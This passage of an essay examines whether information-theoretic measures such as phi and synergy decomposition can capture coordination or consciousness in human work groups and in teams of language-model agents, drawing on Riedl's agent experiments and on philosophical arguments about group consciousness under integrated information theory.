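Riedl ran the game 200 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, the agents got the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests resembles phi. It measures how well the team's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, and others shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved individual habits but broke the alignment between agents. These comparisons show what a team would score without any coordination, a useful safeguard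 that Engel and Malone's studies lack.

Only about 3.5% of the runs were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. But when Riedl combined the *p*-values from all the runs, the result was significant (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶). So the teams in general seem to have synergy, but the test can't reliably detect it in a particular team. That would seriously limit the use of such a score to monitor one group at work.

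The three conditions also show a problem with subtracting redundancy. Agents told to think about the others were the only ones whose guesses, taken three at a time, gave clear information about the team's next error. Yet the evidence from the phi-like test was weakest for these teams (*p* = 0.02, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ for teams that got only the rules). Riedl notes that redundancy lowers this score, and says these teams settled on a shared approach that made their behaviour stable but redundant. A whole-minus-parts score may therefore understate coordination in the most coordinated teams.

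Riedl then measured synergy and redundancy separately and tested whether they predicted success. Neither predicted it alone, but the combination did (β = 0.24, *p* = 0.014), and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. Plausibly, a team needs redundancy to keep working toward the same goal and synergy to divide up the work. If so, phi subtracts redundancy even though good teams need it.

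This is a single result from one artificial game, and Riedl measured synergy only between pairs of agents. The prompts also changed how the agents coordinated without significantly changing how often they won. An analysis of whether the instruction to think about others helped by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). In further runs, agents running on Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 showed similar signs of synergy, but those running on the much smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to stop the total from swinging back and forth.

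### What "integration" means

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that the word "integration" causes part of the confusion. People use it both for redundancy, where parts act as one, as a rowing crew mostly does, and for synergy, where parts cooperate by contributing different things, as a surgical team mostly does. "Differentiation" can likewise mean either that the parts are independent or that they complement one another.

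Engel and Malone reply to the criticisms of phi that it still measures differentiation and integration. They may be right, but phi rises with the surgical team's kind of integration and falls with the rowing crew's, and Adam Smith's specialists probably need some of both kinds.

Riedl and Rosas also want researchers to measure information about an outcome that matters for the task. Phi measures only how well a group's activity predicts its own later activity. Four people arguing about lunch could get the same score as four people solving a Sudoku if they took turns in the same way. Engel and Malone can relate phi to performance only afterwards, by correlating the two across many groups. With a decomposition, researchers can start from the outcome and identify which members carry information about it, alone or together.

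A full decomposition requires much more computation than integrated information. Riedl and Rosas say that it becomes intractable with six or more parts, and they accept integrated information as a simpler summary that can complement it. Engel and Malone's four-person groups are small enough for a full decomposition. For twenty-six Wikipedia editors or 100 computers, researchers would have to combine results from pairs or triplets, and could miss synergy that involves more members at once.

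## Does a phi score show that a group of people or AI agents is conscious?

Engel and Malone never claimed that a phi score shows a group is conscious, though they went further in their 2017 preprint than in the published article. In a section of the preprint on measuring the consciousness of groups, they write that their results don't prove that groups can be conscious, which they consider mainly a philosophical question, but are consistent with two intuitions. The first is that people generally do better at tasks when they are more conscious, and groups with higher phi also did better. The second is that if the internet is conscious in some sense, one might expect it to be getting more so, and its measured phi rose.

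The correlation between phi and group performance is very weak evidence of consciousness. Many things correlate with good performance without being signs of consciousness, including the number of words the same groups typed. The point about the internet depends on the assumption that the internet is conscious, so it can't help show that it is.

The preprint also suggests weakening or dropping IIT's "exclusion postulate", the rule that among overlapping or nested systems only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Without that rule, a conscious group could have conscious members.

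The 2018 article omits the whole section. In it, Engel and Malone mention the exclusion postulate only as an extra requirement of the theory. They add that groups that perform well also seem to have the kinds of complexity that neuroscientists consider necessary, but not sufficient, for consciousness. This claim is much easier to defend, since a group can meet a necessary condition for consciousness without being conscious.

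### Malone on Apple

Malone was bolder in *Superminds* (2018), a book about people and computers thinking together. In an extract that Quartz published, he goes through five common meanings of "conscious" and argues that Apple, including its employees, machines and buildings, fits all of them.

Four of the five concern what Apple does. It responds to its surroundings, for example by suing Samsung over iPhone patents. It is self-aware, because it monitors its own performance and teaches its managers how it differs from other companies. It pursues goals, such as profit and good products. And it integrates information, because the heads of engineering, marketing and retail all report directly to the chief executive and combine their knowledge at a weekly meeting.

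Only the fifth meaning concerns experience, and Malone speculates openly about it. He suggests that Apple may have felt something like hunger in 1997, when it had about 90 days of cash left, and something like pain when Steve Jobs died. He says nobody will ever know for sure, but thinks it short-sighted to rule such experiences out.

Malone answers the objection that only Apple's employees are conscious by saying that the same reasoning would make individual neurons conscious and not the brain. This is a good reply to the claim that a whole can never be conscious when its parts do all the work, but it doesn't show that Apple itself is conscious.

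The philosopher Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates awareness from experience. Awareness means having information and being able to use it, and List accepts that organisations literally have it. List compares a university that shuts down for the holidays, and responds only to an emergency such as a scandal, to someone asleep. Experience is what it feels like to see red or be in pain. Even if a shortage of cash plays the same role in Apple as hunger does in an animal, we still don't know whether Apple feels anything.

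### Why phi can't stand in for Φ

IIT is a theory of experience, but even if it is correct, the phi scores don't measure how conscious a group is.

One reason is that phi can't distinguish influence from correlation. Suppose Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms and hear the same random series of beeps, but Ben's feed runs one step late. Each talks whenever they hear a beep. Whether Ann talked one step ago perfectly predicts whether Ben talks now, and phi is 1 bit, exactly as if Ben were copying Ann. Yet neither affects the other, so the pair integrates no information in IIT's sense. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by asking Ann to talk when there was no beep and checking whether Ben followed. Engel and Malone only observed their groups, whose members were all responding to the same tasks.

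Phi also doesn't measure unused abilities, such as a committee member's ability to interrupt when they never did. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that silent neurons contribute to experience but would stop contributing if a drug disabled them, even though their recorded activity would look the same.

The choice of units matters too. According to Tononi and Koch, the right units and time scale are those at which Φ is highest, which for human consciousness are probably neurons over about a tenth of a second. Engel and Malone chose the delay with the highest average phi, which is a little like IIT's rule, but they assumed that the units were people.

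Their coding also limits how high a score can go, though it presumably has no effect on how conscious a group is. The software sorted each person's volume into two levels, so a group of four has only 16 possible combined states and its phi can't exceed 4 bits. With four levels, the limit would have been 8 bits.

Nobody has scored a human brain on the same scale. According to Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, researchers can calculate Φ rigorously only for very small networks, because the numbers of states, subsystems and possible cuts all grow exponentially. A typical example has three to six on/off units. Applying the exclusion postulate to a work group would require knowing whether the group's Φ is higher than that of each member's brain, and Engel and Malone's data contain neither value.

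Albantakis notes that some researchers separate "weak" IIT, the search for measurable correlates of integrated information, from "strong" IIT, an account of what experience is in any physical system. For the best-known practical measure in brains, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response, and calculate how hard that response is to compress. Tononi and Koch report that this score dropped in deep sleep and under anaesthesia in every person tested. Researchers could check the measure against people who were able to say whether they had been conscious. Phi scores for groups involve no such intervention, and researchers can't check them in a comparable way because there is no group that we already know to be conscious.

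### The exclusion postulate

According to Tononi and Koch, a group can have some Φ without being conscious. When two people talk, they affect each other, so the pair has some Φ. But each brain has far more, so IIT implies that each person has an experience and the pair has none of its own. In a small network that they use as an illustration, five separate clusters each have a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system they form has only 0.03, so only the clusters count as conscious.

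IIT's proponents would expect a work group to have a positive phi even if it isn't conscious. A correlation between phi and performance isn't evidence against their view either, since a group's Φ could vary a great deal while staying below the Φ of its members' brains.

Their case for the postulate starts from the claim that experience has definite borders, and that nobody has a second, smaller experience alongside their main one. They also argue that if an element belonged to several conscious systems at once, we would be counting its effects several times.

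The main objection is that a person could lose consciousness because of something happening elsewhere. Engel and Malone imagine a democracy whose citizens become so densely connected online that its Φ exceeds theirs, making them all unconscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that there would have to be an exact tipping point. In a large and complicated enough election, one more mail-in ballot could make every voter unconscious without changing how any of them behave.

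Tononi and Koch accept a version of this. If future technology linked two brains so tightly that their joint Φ exceeded that of either brain, they say, the two minds would disappear and a single "über-mind" would replace them. They see this as the reverse of surgery that cuts the connection between the two halves of a brain and turns one mind into two. The comparison makes the merger easier to believe. The election is harder to accept because the voters' brains could stay as they were, whereas linking two brains changes how both work. The election is also far-fetched, but that is a weak defence for a theory meant to cover every physical system.

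Dropping the postulate would also allow too many minds. If three elements A, B and C form an irreducible system, the pairs AB, AC and BC may also be irreducible, so there could be four minds where IIT now allows one. A brain would contain a huge number of overlapping minds. Engel and Malone would need a weaker rule that allows a committee and its members to be conscious at the same time without allowing all of these other minds, and they don't propose one.

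### Do groups have much Φ?

List thinks that groups would have very little consciousness under IIT even without the exclusion postulate. Φ is low if there is a cut across which neither part depends much on the other, and List gives three reasons to expect such a cut in a typical organisation:

- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, which depend more on their own members than on one another.
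- Even a central body such as a board of directors would keep much of its orderly functioning if a random process replaced some of its members.
- Most of the information processing happens inside individuals, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount.

List concludes that a group's Φ would be far below that of a rat or mouse. This matters to List partly because, if companies have no experiences, we can justify giving them free speech or other legal rights only by the benefits to individual people.

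The first reason is convincing for a multinational company but weak for four people around a table. The third seems to show less than List wants, because private thinking doesn't reduce the information that passes between people. It makes a group's Φ small compared with a member's, but not necessarily small in itself. List also doesn't calculate Φ for any group, so the comparison with a rat is an informed guess. The argument requires only that high Φ is *necessary* for a high level of consciousness, so it isn't undermined by the objection that some simple number-crunching systems would have a very high Φ without plausibly being conscious.

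Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in an argument addressed to materialists, who think that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but whose heads contain ten million interacting insects instead of neurons. Anyone who accepts that these aliens are conscious accepts that a group can be conscious. Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important, such as pursuing goals, monitoring itself, and responding to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

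The United States also exchanges a great deal of information. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells pick up counts as communication from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴.

However, Schwitzgebel agrees that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a massive computer download presumably isn't conscious. On this view, the information also has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour. Phi doesn't measure this, so a high or low score would have little bearing on Schwitzgebel's argument. List replies that the United States is integrated in Schwitzgebel's informal sense but probably not in IIT's mathematical one. This seems right, but it will only persuade people who think IIT's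 sense is the one that matters.

A small work group is a harder case for Schwitzgebel than a country. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to him, without endorsing the idea, that a group might lack consciousness if its abilities come mostly from its members' own abilities and only slightly from how they are connected. To show the idea's appeal, Schwitzgebel describes a mammoth steered by two little people who sit inside its hump and talk constantly. Engel and Malone's groups of four resemble those two people much more than they resemble ten million insects.

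### Tennis partners and shared memory

In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer argues that List's reasons rule out some kinds of groups but not others. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples often divide up what they remember, so each relies on the other for part of their shared knowledge. Much of the value of a brainstorming session comes from connections between different people's ideas.

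These are good examples of people depending on one another, but they show only that a group's Φ is above zero, which List already grants, not that it is anywhere near an animal's. Some of the coordination between tennis players comes from watching the same ball, much as Ann and Ben heard the same beeps. Kramer also counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas IIT's Φ depends on a system's whole causal structure, whatever the system is for.

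Kramer also has to reject the exclusion postulate, since the players are surely conscious themselves. This leads to what philosophers call the "combination problem" of how several people's experiences could make up one further experience. Suppose one person sees only red and another sees only blue. A group mind that saw both colours would have neither person's experience, because each was an experience of only one colour.

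Kramer answers that experiences can change when they become part of the group's experience while staying the same for the individuals. That may be coherent, but it doesn't explain how the experiences combine. Kramer expects any group experience to be patchy and tied to a task. A company would have none outside working hours, and a platoon might see and hear but probably wouldn't feel touch.

### Teams of AI agents

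Artificial systems raise a different problem for IIT's proponents, who think consciousness depends on the hardware and not on the program. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. They say one would have to analyse the computer's physical parts, such as its transistors, to find out whether it is conscious. They suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny systems with very low Φ.

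In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a small network of on/off units and to a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. The two did the same thing, but according to the theory they didn't have the same experience. This result didn't depend on what the simulated network was doing.

According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT would treat a silicon brain as conscious in the same sense as a human if its physical causal structure were similar enough, so the theory isn't biased in favour of biology.

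IIT's proponents could therefore infer almost nothing about consciousness from a phi score for a team of software agents. Researchers would calculate the score from the agents' messages or guesses, and the agents are parts of a program. If the same program produced the same messages on two very different machines, phi would be the same, but Φ might differ.

The internet is a slightly different case, because its computers are physical objects. Tononi and Koch say that each computer could in principle be set to switch on or off depending on how many signals it received from others, and that such a network might have high Φ, though they say the internet certainly doesn't work like this now. In Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Universal?*, Koch calls the idea that it feels like something to be the internet completely speculative, though conceivable.

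Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, are more open to conscious software. Some functionalist views also allow that a group could be conscious. For example, global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts and sends it back out to all of them. List notes that a group could have such an exchange, but doubts that the theory explains experience as opposed to awareness. Agents that share a message board might have one too. A phi score wouldn't reveal such an exchange, because very different patterns of communication can give the same score.

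Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a version of functionalism that is closer to IIT than one might expect. They agree with IIT that matching a brain's behaviour isn't enough for consciousness, since an enormous lookup table could give the same answers. They argue that consciousness depends on how a system's internal states affect one another, including how they would respond to interventions, and that these states must be real distinctions within the system, not labels chosen by an observer. If consciousness depends only on this organisation, then a simulation that has all of it is conscious, and anyone who denies this has to say which part is missing. IIT's proponents point to the hardware's own causal structure, so the two sides disagree about which structure matters.

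On Kanai and Ma's view, phi falls short for software agents much as it does for people, because researchers calculate it from passive recordings and choose the on/off labels themselves. Riedl found signs of synergy in teams of language models but states that synergy among agents doesn't imply consciousness. To apply Kanai and Ma's test to such a team, researchers would have to change what individual agents receive or remember, trace the effects through the rest of the team, and compare the resulting structure with that of a system already known to be conscious.
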